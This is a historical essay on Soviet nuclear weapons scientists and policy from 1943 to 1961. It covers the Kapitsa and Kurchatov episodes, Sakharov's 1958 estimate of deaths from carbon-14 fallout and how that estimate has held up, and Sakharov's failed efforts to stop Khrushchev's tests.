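# Soviet weapons scientists and government policy, from Sakharov to Velikhov

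## 1943 to 1957: physicists inside the Soviet nuclear weapons program

The Soviet Union began work on nuclear weapons in early 1943 and tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and its first hydrogen bomb in August 1953. The physicists who built these weapons lived far better than most Soviet citizens, but the police watched them closely. Some tried to influence what the leadership did with the bombs. The two best known are Andrei Sakharov (1921–1989), a designer of the hydrogen bomb who argued against nuclear tests and ended up in internal exile, and Yevgeny Velikhov (1935–2024), a plasma physicist who stayed in favor and advised Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, on how to answer the American missile defense program of the 1980s. Neither man sat on the small committee that made the decisions, so each had to persuade its members.

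A few technical terms recur in their arguments. An atomic bomb releases energy through fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium-235 into two roughly equal parts (Gorelik, *The Metamorphosis of Andrei Sakharov*, 1999). A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and it can be far more powerful. A bomb's yield is the energy of its explosion, stated as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15,000 tons; by the mid-1950s designers were counting in megatons, or millions of tons. Fallout is the radioactive debris that an explosion throws into the air and that later comes down with dust, rain and snow, sometimes very far away. Missile defense, which hardly mattered while aircraft still carried the bombs, means systems that try to destroy attacking missiles or their warheads in flight.

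### Who decided on weapons

The Communist Party and the government both shaped policy, but the party had more authority. The Politburo, a committee of about ten men under the party's General Secretary, made the main state decisions. It was called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966, and the party leader was called First Secretary from 1953 to 1966. Permanent departments of the Central Committee, the larger party body, supervised the ministries. The government's defense industry ministries designed and built weapons, and the Military-Industrial Commission, which took its lasting form in 1957, coordinated their work. Many men held office in both the party and the government. The U.S. Naval Institute (1953) printed a table for 1949 that lists Stalin as head of both the Politburo and the Council of Ministers, and Lavrenty Beria as a member of both, in charge of the police ministries and atomic research.

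Beria had run the bomb project since August 1945 through the Special Committee. His rivals arrested him in June 1953, three months after Stalin's death, and at a Central Committee meeting a week later his former subordinates accused him of having ordered a hydrogen bomb test without telling the party or the government. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok, in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994), call the charge absurd because the test was still more than a month away and the accusers authorized it themselves. But the charge did establish that the bomb belonged to the party and the government. From then on the Central Committee's Defense Department and the military-industrial officials of the Council of Ministers oversaw the program, and a new ministry with the cover name Medium Machine Building ran it. Physicists who wanted to influence policy needed someone in this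 structure, preferably at the top, to read their views.

The Academy of Sciences was somewhat separate from the bomb program, which belonged to the defense industry. The government had taken direct charge of the Academy in 1934, moved it from Leningrad to Moscow, and given it many more research institutes in 1938 and 1939. The Academy had been an assembly of a few respected scholars, but it became what Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, calls a substitute for a ministry of science. The leading bomb designers became members, which gave them a rank that did not depend on their ministry.

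Igor Kurchatov was scientific director of the whole program from 1943 until his death in 1960. He and most of the other key people came from Abram Ioffe's physics institute in Leningrad, the historian David Holloway recalls in an interview for the Nuclear Museum. One was Yuli Khariton, who headed weapons design at the closed city of Arzamas-16 from 1946 to 1992. Some of Kurchatov's reputation for uncanny scientific intuition rested on espionage. Holloway notes in the Cold War International History Project bulletin that Kurchatov knew in detail what the Americans were doing, and that he and Khariton based the first Soviet bomb on a report that used information from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Igor Tamm, a Moscow theorist, headed the theory division of the Academy's Physics Institute. According to PBS, Kurchatov asked him in 1948 to assemble a team to check other people's calculations for a hydrogen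 bomb.

### What the state offered and what it took

On the evening of 25 January 1946, Stalin met Kurchatov for an hour, with Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, present. According to Kurchatov (1946), *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, Stalin thought Soviet scientists were too modest to notice that they lived badly. He said the state had suffered much but could still let several thousand people live well and several thousand "better than very well", with their own dachas and cars, and that there would be prizes for great deeds. The notes also record misgivings about whether Ioffe, Kapitsa and two other physicists were working for the benefit of the motherland. Two months later a decree raised scientists' salaries and the country's spending on research.

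In return the physicists accepted police surveillance and secrecy so deep that few people inside the program had a view of the whole. A KGB report of December 1957 on Lev Landau, a great theorist who had done calculations for the bomb, shows how closely the police listened. The Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) gives the report in an unverified English translation. The KGB drew on informers around Landau and on microphones, some of which had evidently recorded him at home. He called himself "an educated slave". In 1952 he had decided to do as little weapons work as he could, and to avoid it carefully because open refusal was dangerous. In January 1953, at the height of an anti-Semitic campaign, Landau, who was Jewish, told a friend that if not for the ethnicity entry in his passport he would do only pure science, but "The classified projects give me some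 influence".

By 1956 Landau was telling visitors that the Soviet system was fascist and that criminals ran the country. The KGB recorded these remarks and sent them to the Central Committee. Landau kept his institute post and was not arrested, but he lost hope of travelling abroad. The police had jailed him before the war and released him after a year, partly because Pyotr Kapitsa pleaded for him. Physicists could therefore speak freely among themselves, but informers were listening, and this freedom depended on the state's need for them.

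In the early 1950s, Sakharov asked Beria why the Soviets were always catching up with the West instead of moving ahead. The Andrei Sakharov Foundation's *56th anniversary of Letter of the Three* (2026) recounts the exchange and paraphrases Beria's reply as essentially a concession that a market economy in a free country produced better results. Sakharov suffered no consequences for the question, which was impertinent but also concerned how to build better bombs.

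### Kapitsa leaves the bomb project

Kapitsa had been a star of Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge until 1934, when the Soviet authorities refused to let him return from a visit home. In the West he was later reputed to have refused to work on the bomb. The New York Review of Books lists this among the legends about him, alongside the rumor that he was the Soviet "atom tsar".

Kapitsa's letters to Stalin support neither version. In 1945 he ran the country's oxygen industry, which was almost a small ministry, and he and Kurchatov were the only scientists among the nine members of Beria's Special Committee. On 3 October he wrote to Stalin to complain of Beria's rudeness and asked to leave his administrative posts. He argued that the country would sooner or later have to give scientists the rank that patriarchs had once held beside the tsars. Stalin did not answer, and on 25 November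 Kapitsa wrote again, this time only about the bomb. He compared Beria to a conductor who held the baton but could not read the score. He wrote that the project needed a single plan and a single commander, chosen for what he had already accomplished, and that scientists should countersign administrators' orders.

*Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov 1991) prints long extracts from these letters, and Kapitsa does not object to the bomb as such in any of them. Kozhevnikov (also spelled Kojevnikov) suspects that Kapitsa's offer to resign was rhetoric and that he wanted to run the project himself. The line about past accomplishments fits this reading, because it repeated a common complaint about Kurchatov, whom few colleagues had considered a top physicist. Kapitsa also wanted to concentrate on one route to the bomb and look for quicker and cheaper methods, while Kurchatov was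 pursuing several kinds of reactor and several ways of separating isotopes at once. Two months later, Stalin told Kurchatov that there was no need to seek out the cheapest paths, which reads almost like a reply to Kapitsa.

Stalin accepted Kapitsa's resignation in December 1945. The following August the government also removed him from the oxygen industry and from his own institute, officially because his oxygen equipment had fallen short. Kozhevnikov thinks Beria probably arranged the dismissals, though he has only circumstantial evidence. Kapitsa spent the next years doing small experiments at his country house and got his institute back in 1955, after Beria's death. He had lost his position, but not his liberty, for telling Stalin in writing that the head of the bomb project was not up to the job. His criticism was limited to how science was organized, and he did not raise the question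 of whether the country should have the bomb or what it should do with it.

### The story that the bomb saved Soviet physics

In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko won official backing for his version of biology, and genetics became a forbidden science. Physicists had reason to fear the same treatment. Some philosophers and university professors accused quantum physicists of "idealism", a serious charge in a state whose official philosophy was materialism. Preparations began for a national conference of physicists in March 1949, but it never took place. According to physicists' folklore, Kurchatov told Beria, and perhaps Stalin, that the conference would disrupt work on the bomb. Holloway accepts this account in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), his history of the early program. The American Spectator's review of the book, also titled *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), repeats from it Stalin's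 order to Beria to "Leave them in peace".

In 1991 Kojevnikov still thought that Kurchatov had probably stopped the meeting. He had changed his mind by 1996, after studying the files of the party, the ministry and the Academy. What they record looks more like a fight over jobs, journals and resources between Moscow University and the better-placed physicists of the Academy than a purge ordered from above. The organizing committee held 41 long sessions. It reserved a hall, set quotas for 600 participants, printed invitations and drafted a resolution that blamed Landau and Ioffe for servility toward the West and Kapitsa for "cosmopolitanism". These plans would have changed who was in charge, but would not have outlawed relativity or quantum mechanics.

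The conference did not open on 21 March as planned, and the minister of higher education proposed 10 May instead. On 9 April the Central Committee's Secretariat, which handled many small decisions every day, approved a note from its propaganda department that recommended a delay without naming a new date. The conference never took place. Kojevnikov found no document connecting Kurchatov, Beria or Stalin with this decision. He adds that nobody could have argued, even in private official talk, that correct philosophy might harm correct physics, and that Kurchatov, still five months from his first successful test, did not have great influence. He attributes the outcome to a quiet bureaucratic maneuver by Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president.

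That last step is also a guess. Vavilov "apparently" managed to be in the room because he had other business with the Secretariat that day, and a word from Kurchatov to Beria would not have left a written record either. Still, several documents support the duller account and none supports the folklore. The bomb did give physicists in the project some protection. By Kojevnikov's account, the critics on the committee left them alone, but the committee critics' draft resolution named Landau, who had worked on the bomb calculations, so the protection may have been limited. This evidence falls well short of showing that the bomb saved Soviet physics.

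### Sakharov's recruitment and his reasons

Sakharov was 24 when he read about Hiroshima in a newspaper on his way to the bakery, and his knees buckled. He turned down invitations to join the atomic project in 1946 and 1947. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, he did not want to leave fundamental science or his teacher, Tamm. These objections were not moral, and they no longer kept him out once Tamm received the hydrogen bomb assignment in June 1948 and took Sakharov with him.

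Tamm's group was assigned to check a design by Yakov Zeldovich's team. Within months Sakharov proposed a different design, which he called the *sloika*, or layer cake. It surrounds an atomic bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. The atomic explosion compresses and heats the fusion fuel. The fusion reactions then release fast neutrons, which split more uranium in the neighboring layers. Vitaly Ginzburg, also in the group, supplied a better fusion fuel, a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Tamm and Sakharov moved to Arzamas-16 in the spring of 1950, and the layer cake was tested successfully on 12 August 1953. Sakharov received the first of his three Hero of Socialist Labor titles that year.

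Sakharov wrote in his memoirs, quoted in RFE/RL's *Andrei Sakharov And The Massive 'Tsar Bomba' That Turned Him Against Nukes*, that nobody asked whether he wanted to join the weapons work and that he had "no real choice in the matter", but that the energy he brought to it was his own. In a passage reproduced in the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*, he calls the work horrible and inhuman, and says that he felt like a soldier in a scientific war, having missed the real one. According to von Hippel (2017), in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, he also pointed to the danger of letting the other country have a monopoly, as his American counterparts did. In 1953 the officials above him saw the bomb's purpose the same way. That July, Avraami Zavenyagin, a deputy minister in charge of the program, told the Central Committee that the hydrogen bomb would end America's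 second monopoly, as the atomic bomb had ended the first.

### The warning of 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, three times the yield its designers had predicted. Fallout came down over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. By the end of the month Kurchatov and three senior colleagues, Abram Alikhanov, Isaak Kikoin and Alexander Vinogradov, had drafted an article with the help of their minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev. On 1 April Malyshev sent it to Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, with copies to Molotov and to Georgy Malenkov, the head of the government. He suggested publishing it under the names of other scientists who were well known abroad and had no connection to the bomb.

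Smirnov and Zubok found a copy of the article in the Central Committee's archive. It was ostensibly a rebuttal of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan, under which the nuclear powers would have pooled uranium and plutonium for peaceful uses, but it went well beyond that. The physicists objected that power stations also produce material for bombs. They wrote that fusion had removed any practical limit on yield, and that a single bomb could destroy every residential building within 10 to 15 kilometers. Defense was practically impossible, so a nuclear war would devastate all the countries that fought it, and fallout would spread the damage to everyone else. They warned that in a few years the stockpiles would be large enough to make life impossible over the whole globe, and that about a hundred hydrogen bombs would have the same effect. They wanted a complete ban on the military use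 of atomic energy.

The estimate of a hundred bombs was too pessimistic. Atmospheric tests later released several hundred megatons, spread over years and remote places, and did much less harm than predicted. The article got into trouble for contradicting party doctrine, not for its physics. The doctrine held that socialism would win any future world war, while the draft implied that no one would survive one.

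Malenkov had already said something similar in public. On 12 March he told voters that a new world war would mean the end of world civilization. TIME's *The Cold War* reported that this was news to the Russians, whose leaders had always promised that only capitalism would perish. Smirnov and Zubok think he may have had early word of the physicists' views, but they cannot show it, and he spoke before the draft was finished. Someone, presumably Khrushchev, Molotov or both, vetoed the article, though Molotov used its case against Atoms for Peace in his formal reply to Washington. Malenkov's rivals attacked his statement, and in April he retracted it and declared that an atomic war would bring down the capitalist system. In January 1955 Khrushchev called the original statement "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful", and Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if all must die: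 "It would be better to supply everyone with coffins now". Malenkov lost his post in February.

Khrushchev soon adopted the view he had condemned. At the Geneva summit in July 1955 his defense minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, agreed with Eisenhower about what a few hundred hydrogen bombs would do to the atmosphere, and in 1956 the party congress dropped the doctrine that another world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok infer that the physicists' warning had persuaded the leaders, and they credit Kurchatov with a critical role in educating them. Smirnov had worked on bombs at Arzamas-16, which may have influenced their conclusion, and their evidence is mostly the order of events. Khrushchev could also have learned of the danger from American officials, who were describing the effects of hydrogen bombs at press conferences, or from Zhukov, who in September 1954 had supervised an exercise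 in which 44,000 soldiers staged a mock battle just after a real atomic explosion. The documents do show that the leaders had received the physicists' argument by April 1954, suppressed it while it could help Malenkov, and adopted it once he was no longer a rival.

### The test of November 1955

Soviet designers, Sakharov among them, could not make the layer cake much bigger, so they turned to a scheme in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. This scheme has no obvious upper limit. They tested it on 22 November 1955. Wellerstein (2014) writes in *Sakharov's turning point* that the bomb, which was dropped from an aircraft, was designed for three megatons, but that the Soviets set it off at half strength to limit fallout and other trouble. Even so, the blast wave killed a soldier in a trench and a two-year-old girl in a village shelter. Sakharov wrote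 in his memoirs that the deaths weighed on him.

Sakharov also described the dinner that evening. As the guest of honor, he gave the first toast, and he hoped that their bombs would always explode as well as this one had, over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the senior officer at the test, replied with a joke. An old man prays in front of an icon, "Harden me and guide me." His wife calls from the stove that he should pray only for the hardness, because she can do the guiding herself. Nobody laughed much. Sakharov, writing more than twenty years later, recalled feeling as if he had been whipped. He had no doubt the marshal meant that the scientists had made the weapon but the party and the military would decide how to use it.

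It was a fair description of how the Soviet Union worked, and Sakharov had known this for years. He stayed at Arzamas-16. Early in 1957 Kurchatov asked him to write an article on the radiation from a new American "clean" bomb, and Sakharov began to estimate how many people nuclear tests would kill.

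## 1958: Sakharov's estimate of the deaths caused by nuclear tests

In 1957 Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, promised a bomb that would produce almost no fallout. The substances that worried the public most, such as strontium-90, are fragments of split uranium or plutonium nuclei, so a bomb that got nearly all its energy from fusion would leave very few of them. Von Hippel (2022) writes in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* that Teller turned President Eisenhower against a test ban by arguing that more tests would lead to "virtually clean weapons". Kurchatov had requested Sakharov's article as the Soviet reply, but Sakharov treated it as more than a propaganda exercise, according to the American Institute of Physics in *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*.

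Another Soviet physicist, Ovsei Leipunskii, published first. Fusion releases neutrons, and those that escape into the air turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon with a half-life of about 5,700 years. Living things absorb it along with ordinary carbon. In December 1957, in *Harmful effects of the radioactivity from explosion of pure hydrogen bombs*, Leipunskii estimated that ten megatons of pure fusion explosions would cause about as many victims over all time as ten megatons of ordinary fission explosions. Von Hippel thinks this article alerted Sakharov to carbon-14. But Leipunskii thanked Sakharov in it for discussion and advice, and Sakharov later thanked Leipunskii, so it is hard to say who alerted whom.

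### Why the censors let it through

In 1954 the party leadership suppressed Kurchatov's article on the dangers of nuclear war. Sakharov's scientific argument that every nuclear test killed people came at a better time, when it was useful to the Soviet government. On 31 March 1958 Khrushchev had announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did the same. The United States and Britain replied that they would talk, but only after finishing the tests they had planned.

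Kurchatov asked Sakharov to write two articles, one scholarly and one popular. Sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, a chapter of an online biography, places this request after Khrushchev's announcement, though Sakharov remembered writing the scholarly paper in 1957. Khrushchev personally approved the popular article. It came out that summer in several languages, in a magazine that the Soviet Union distributed abroad, but Soviet readers could not get it. In extracts reproduced by the Sakharov Center, Sakharov warned that even the smallest dose of radiation is dangerous. He also wrote that fallout from a bomb exploded at ground level creates a zone of mortal danger hundreds of kilometers long and 20 to 40 kilometers wide.

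The scholarly paper appeared in June in *Atomic Energy*, the journal that had published Leipunskii's article. The US government had the journal translated, but hardly anyone in the West noticed the paper because Sakharov was unknown outside the Soviet weapons program.

### From neutrons to a radiation dose

Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, first estimated how many neutrons a nuclear explosion releases. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases about 180 million electron-volts (MeV) of energy and leaves on average 1.5 spare neutrons, or one for every 120 MeV. In a fusion bomb that burns lithium and heavy hydrogen, the reactions use up most of the neutrons they make. Sakharov calculated that each cycle of the main reactions yields 22 MeV and leaves a fifth of a neutron, or one for every 110 MeV. Because the two figures are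 so close, he used the same number for every bomb, about 2 × 10²⁶ neutrons per megaton, nearly all of which become carbon-14. A bomb fueled with liquid heavy hydrogen would release many more, but he left it out because designers had lost interest in it.

Sakharov next estimated how much of this carbon-14 decays inside human bodies. He based the estimate on natural carbon-14, which let him avoid modelling the movement of carbon through air, oceans and living things. Cosmic rays make carbon-14 in the upper atmosphere at a steady rate of roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁹ atoms per second over the whole Earth. Living matter has long been in balance with this supply, and each gram of carbon in it undergoes 0.25 decays per second. Dividing the decay rate by the production rate gives 2 × 10⁻²⁰, the average number of decays that one new atom of carbon-14 will contribute, over all future time, to a given gram of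 living carbon. Multiplying this by the number of neutrons from a megaton gives 4.5 million decays per gram. The method works if the Earth's carbon cycle stays much the same for thousands of years, as Sakharov assumed.

Each decay leaves about 0.05 MeV in the surrounding tissue, and carbon makes up 18 percent of body weight, so the dose from one megaton is 7.5 millionths of a sievert. The sievert measures radiation dose by its biological damage. Sakharov used an older unit, the roentgen, and one sievert is about 100 of his roentgens. He took a lethal dose to be about six sieverts.

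No one person would receive the whole 7.5 millionths of a sievert, because the carbon-14 delivers it over about 8,000 years, across hundreds of generations. Sakharov expected the world's population to average 30 billion over that period, ten or eleven times what it was in 1958. Multiplying the dose by this population gives 225,000 person-sieverts per megaton. A person-sievert is one sievert received by one person, or smaller doses to several people that add up to one sievert.

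### From a dose to a number of victims

Adding up tiny doses this way makes sense only under the linear no-threshold assumption, which holds that harm is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. On this assumption, if one sievert to each of a thousand people causes 30 serious illnesses, a thousandth of a sievert to each of a million people also causes 30.

Sakharov had a different argument for each kind of harm. A single ionization, in which radiation knocks an electron loose, can change a gene, so he expected mutations to rise in direct proportion to dose. About 2 percent of births involved a hereditary disease. Experiments with mice suggested that natural radiation caused 5 percent of mutations, and a person received about a tenth of a sievert from natural sources in 60 years. These figures give 0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 0.1, or 0.01, cases of hereditary disease per sievert. For cancer, he reasoned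 that the effects of different carcinogenic chemicals add together, and he saw no reason why the effects of radiation should not add to them too. He put the risk at 0.01 to 0.02 per sievert and found partial support in the leukemia rate among radiologists.

His other estimates were much rougher. Radiologists died about five years early after doses of probably no more than ten sieverts, from which he estimated another 0.01 per sievert for premature aging and death. He also worried that radiation might produce more dangerous viruses and bacteria. He admitted that this effect was difficult to evaluate but thought it might do as much harm as the hereditary diseases.

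All these effects together came to 0.06 serious cases per sievert "without deductions for 'vagueness'". To allow for that vagueness, Sakharov used 0.03 in the rest of the paper, three times the hereditary risk alone, and called it probably conservative. Multiplying 0.03 by 225,000 person-sieverts and rounding down slightly gives his figure of 6,600 victims per megaton. He estimated that all tests so far totaled 50 megatons, which makes 330,000 victims. Using 0.06 would have doubled both figures.

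The better-known figure of 10,000 victims per megaton also includes those of strontium-90, which lodges in the bones, and cesium-137, which irradiates people from outside. Sakharov used Leipunskii's data for both. Per megaton, strontium gives the bones a dose some 15 or 20 times as large as the one from carbon-14. But it harms only the skeleton, and it decays within a few generations, so he counted only the 2.5 billion people alive at the time, rather than the 30 billion he used for carbon-14. Strontium and cesium together added about half as many victims as carbon-14, which raised the total to 10,000 per megaton and 500,000 for all tests to date. He thought the real number might already be close to a million. In his memoirs, quoted in sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist*, he wrote that each megaton killed 10,000 people, but the paper's count also includes people who would live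 with a hereditary disease.

The two figures matter for the dispute with Teller because even a perfectly clean bomb would produce carbon-14, which would cause 6,600 deaths per megaton. Such a bomb would prevent only the other third of the deaths, though people in 1958 might have known those victims, since strontium and cesium would do their harm within two generations.

### How the estimate has held up

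A few months later the American chemist Linus Pauling, who campaigned against nuclear tests, published a similar calculation. He expected the carbon-14 from 30 megatons to cause gross physical or mental defects in 55,000 children. That is about 1,800 per megaton, compared with Sakharov's estimate of 2,200 cases of hereditary disease. Pauling also counted 170,000 stillbirths and 425,000 deaths of embryos and newborns, which Sakharov did not estimate separately.

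Atmospheric tests continued until 1980 and reached a total of 440 megatons. At 6,600 victims per megaton, Sakharov's method gives about 3 million victims over thousands of years. In his 2022 review, von Hippel compared this with modern figures. A United Nations committee's estimate of the total dose from carbon-14, 26 million person-sieverts, combined with the US National Academies' 2006 estimate of the cancer risk, gives 1.3 to 5.2 million victims.

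| | Sakharov, 1958 | Figures in von Hippel's review |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-14 atoms per megaton | about 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Future world population | 30 billion | 10 billion |
| Carbon-14 dose from 440 megatons | 99 million person-sieverts (scaled up) | 26 million person-sieverts |
| Cancers per sievert | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| Hereditary diseases per sievert | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.0047 (first generation only) |
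| Serious effects per sievert, as used for the total | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| People seriously affected | about 3 million | 1.3 to 5.2 million |

Much of the agreement is luck, because two of Sakharov's errors roughly cancel. By the UN committee's figures, his total dose was nearly four times too high, mostly because he expected three times as many people. His cancer risk was several times too low. Von Hippel had already found this in an appendix to a 1990 reprint of the paper, which put the dose at four times too high and the risk at six times too low. Von Hippel's later review gives Sakharov's overall risk as 0.06 per sievert, which is the sum before the deduction. If Sakharov had used that figure, his method would give almost 6 million victims, slightly more than the top of the modern range.

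Sakharov also used too low a figure for the total yield of the tests. Atmospheric tests had actually totaled about 95 megatons by the end of 1957, so by his own rule there were about 630,000 carbon-14 victims, not 330,000. Neither he nor the UN committee allowed for the burning of fossil fuels, which adds ordinary carbon to the air and dilutes the carbon-14. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by 30 percent between 1958 and 2020, and the dose fell in proportion.

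These corrections matter much less than whether the linear rule holds at such low doses. On Sakharov's figures, the carbon-14 from 50 megatons would give a person about three millionths of a sievert over 60 years, while natural sources give a tenth of a sievert, more than 30,000 times as much. If the body completely repaired the damage from small extra doses, carbon-14 would cause no deaths, however many people were exposed. Sakharov's best answer was his point about cancer, that people already carry damage from natural radiation and chemicals, and that a small extra dose adds to it.

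Nobody can test the estimate by counting the sick, because the 330,000 victims would have fallen ill at a rate of about 40 a year at first, among billions of people who get the same diseases from other causes. The linear rule is the standard assumption, and the modern estimates depend on it as much as Sakharov's did, so their agreement with his does not test the rule. The evidence is weakest for hereditary disease, which he considered first. The National Academies' report noted that studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had not demonstrated any harmful genetic effects, although it assumed a small risk.

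### Victims nobody could name

In the last part of the paper, Sakharov asked what moral and political conclusions followed from the figures. He took up two common defenses of testing. The first was that cosmic rays expose people to more radiation than tests do. He replied that tests add new deaths to those nature already causes, some of them in neutral countries and in future generations. He pointed out that two world wars had added less than 10 percent to the death rate of the twentieth century, and nobody thought this made war normal.

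The other defense of testing was that progress always causes deaths, as cars do. Sakharov rejected the comparison because cars improve people's lives and accidents happen only in individual cases, through the carelessness of someone a court can hold responsible, whereas every nuclear test causes deaths. In his view, the whole moral problem was that the crime would go unpunished, because nobody could prove that radiation had caused a particular death, and that future generations could not defend themselves. He wrote elsewhere, in a passage quoted by the American Institute of Physics, that a scientist's conscience must not distinguish between the suffering of his contemporaries and that of people not yet born.

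Teller concluded from similar facts that fallout did very little harm. In *Our Nuclear Future*, published with Albert Latter in 1958, he estimated that fallout shortened the average life by about two days, and that smoking a pack of cigarettes a day shortened it a thousand times as much. Leipunskii attacked the book in the same issue of *Atomic Energy* that carried Sakharov's paper, and insisted on counting the "illness of the twentieth generation". Two days taken from each of the 2.5 billion people then alive, however, comes to nearly 14 million years of life. A reader could accept both Teller's average and Sakharov's total and still have to decide which one mattered.

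There are fair objections to Sakharov's way of counting. He gave a cancer in the year 7000 the same weight as one in 1958, though doctors may be able to cure it by then. About half of the cancers in the modern estimate are fatal today, and survival is improving. Sakharov wrote that a halt to testing would ease international tension and make nuclear war less likely. He called this the more important benefit but did not calculate it. He also did not address the argument that tests might save lives by making nuclear deterrence more reliable, so a reader who believed that tests prevented a war could accept all his numbers and still favor testing.

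### What the number did for Sakharov

Sakharov had no good answer to Marshal Nedelin's joke as long as the victims were people in a war that the leaders might never fight. But if tests killed people, the designers were already involved in killing them, because they proposed the devices, calculated the yields and helped prepare the explosions. At 10,000 victims per megaton, the 1.6-megaton test of November 1955 would eventually harm about 16,000 people, in addition to the soldier and the little girl it had killed at once.

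The estimate also allowed Sakharov to discuss testing with a physicist's authority. Military leaders could tell him that strategy was none of his business, but they could hardly say the same about neutrons and carbon-14. Because the estimate gave the harm per megaton, he could ask whether the technical results of any particular test were worth the lives lost. He later called the paper an important stage in the development of his moral views on testing.

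The estimate gave Sakharov less authority among his colleagues than one might expect. Most Soviet weapons specialists agreed with Teller that tests were practically safe. Sakharov came to regard atmospheric testing as a crime against humanity, no different from secretly pouring disease germs into a city's water supply. In a passage of his memoirs reprinted in *Andrei Dmitrievich Sakharov* (Berezanskaya and Shaulskaya, 2021), he recalled that nobody around him supported this view.

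Khrushchev's approval did not mean that he agreed with Sakharov. Publishing the argument abroad required no concession from him while the United States was testing and the Soviet Union was not. But Sakharov had made no exception for Soviet bombs, so once the Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September 1958, his argument also applied to Khrushchev's own decisions. Khrushchev would repeatedly reject Sakharov's advice on those decisions.

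## 1958 to 1963: Sakharov's arguments with Khrushchev and the partial test ban

Between 1958 and 1962 Sakharov tried three times to stop Soviet nuclear tests and failed each time. He then recommended a treaty that would ban only the tests that spread fallout, and the Soviet government signed such a treaty in August 1963. Most information about these attempts comes from Sakharov himself, who described them in a 1974 autobiographical essay, printed in The New York Review of Books, and later in his *Memoirs*. The two accounts differ on some details.

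### Kurchatov flies to Yalta

Khrushchev's halt to testing in March 1958 lasted six months. When the Americans and British kept testing, he ordered his designers to prepare to resume. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs, in a passage quoted by sakharov.space, that such a quick reversal would destroy trust in the Soviet Union on an issue that was already very difficult. He also feared that a ban might now be years away, and that tests in the meantime would add tens or even hundreds of megatons, which by his estimate meant hundreds of thousands or millions of victims.

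The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduces the page of the *Memoirs* that lists Sakharov's five proposals. He argued that the Soviet Union should not test for at least a year after Khrushchev's announcement, since the Americans and British had said that they needed only a year. He wanted designers to rework the devices then waiting for tests so that the military could deploy them untested, and he wanted the ministry to drop its doctrine that no device could enter service without a test. He also proposed that the state invest heavily in computers, so that calculations could replace some tests, and develop experiments that imitated parts of an explosion.

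The last two ideas were far ahead of their time. The James Martin Center page compares them to the computing and laboratory programs that the United States later used to maintain its warheads without exploding them. But the computers of 1958 were very weak, and a designer who gave up testing would have had to stay close to designs that had already worked.

In September Sakharov took the proposals to Kurchatov, the only person he thought had any chance of influencing Khrushchev. They talked for about an hour on a bench outside Kurchatov's cottage at his institute. Kurchatov broadly agreed and offered to fly to the Crimea, where Khrushchev was on vacation, if his doctors let him go. They had cut his working hours after an illness.

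Khrushchev turned the proposals down. Sakharov never learned what Khrushchev and Kurchatov had said to each other. He heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and that Kurchatov, who died a year and a half later, never regained his trust. The Soviet tests went ahead, and by November all three powers had finished their planned series and begun a moratorium.

Sakharov later conceded that the new tests were a great success and technically important. This weakens his argument that the Soviet Union could do without them, but not his argument about fallout.

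### The note of July 1961

The three powers did not test in 1959 or 1960, although France began testing in 1960. On 5 July 1961 the Soviet government sent Washington a diplomatic note on ending nuclear tests. Five days later Khrushchev called the leading weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them Soviet tests would soon resume. Sakharov understood that the tests were meant to support a tougher policy on Germany, where the Berlin Wall went up in August.

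Khrushchev had not asked for opinions, but Sakharov wrote a note during the meeting and passed it up to him. In the version he gave in 1974, he warned that new tests would undermine the talks on a test ban and on disarmament, and would start another round of the arms race, especially in intercontinental missiles and missile defense. In the version on sakharov.space, he argued that breaking the moratorium would help the Americans improve their weapons, and asked whether it would not do irreparable harm to the negotiations. He does not mention the victims of fallout in either version. Sakharov was appealing to the interests of the Soviet state, perhaps because he thought Khrushchev would find that more persuasive.

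Khrushchev put Sakharov's note in his breast pocket and invited everyone to dinner. At dinner he talked about it for half an hour or more, calmly at first and then red in the face. He said the Soviet Union must not test less than the United States. He called Sakharov a good scientist who had moved into politics, which he did not understand. Scientists should make bombs and test them, Khrushchev said, and the leaders would help them do it. He said foreign policy had to rest on strength, even if nobody could say so aloud, and that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

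Sakharov's account of Khrushchev's reasoning is consistent with what Khrushchev told Nehru soon afterwards. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), Khrushchev defended the new tests on 6 September as a necessary answer to Western threats, and Nehru warned him about world opinion and the risk of a wider conflict. The archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961) shows that Nehru asked the next day whether the planned 100-megaton explosions would increase harmful radiation. Nehru was friendly to the Soviet Union and raised the same kinds of objections as Sakharov, but the tests went ahead.

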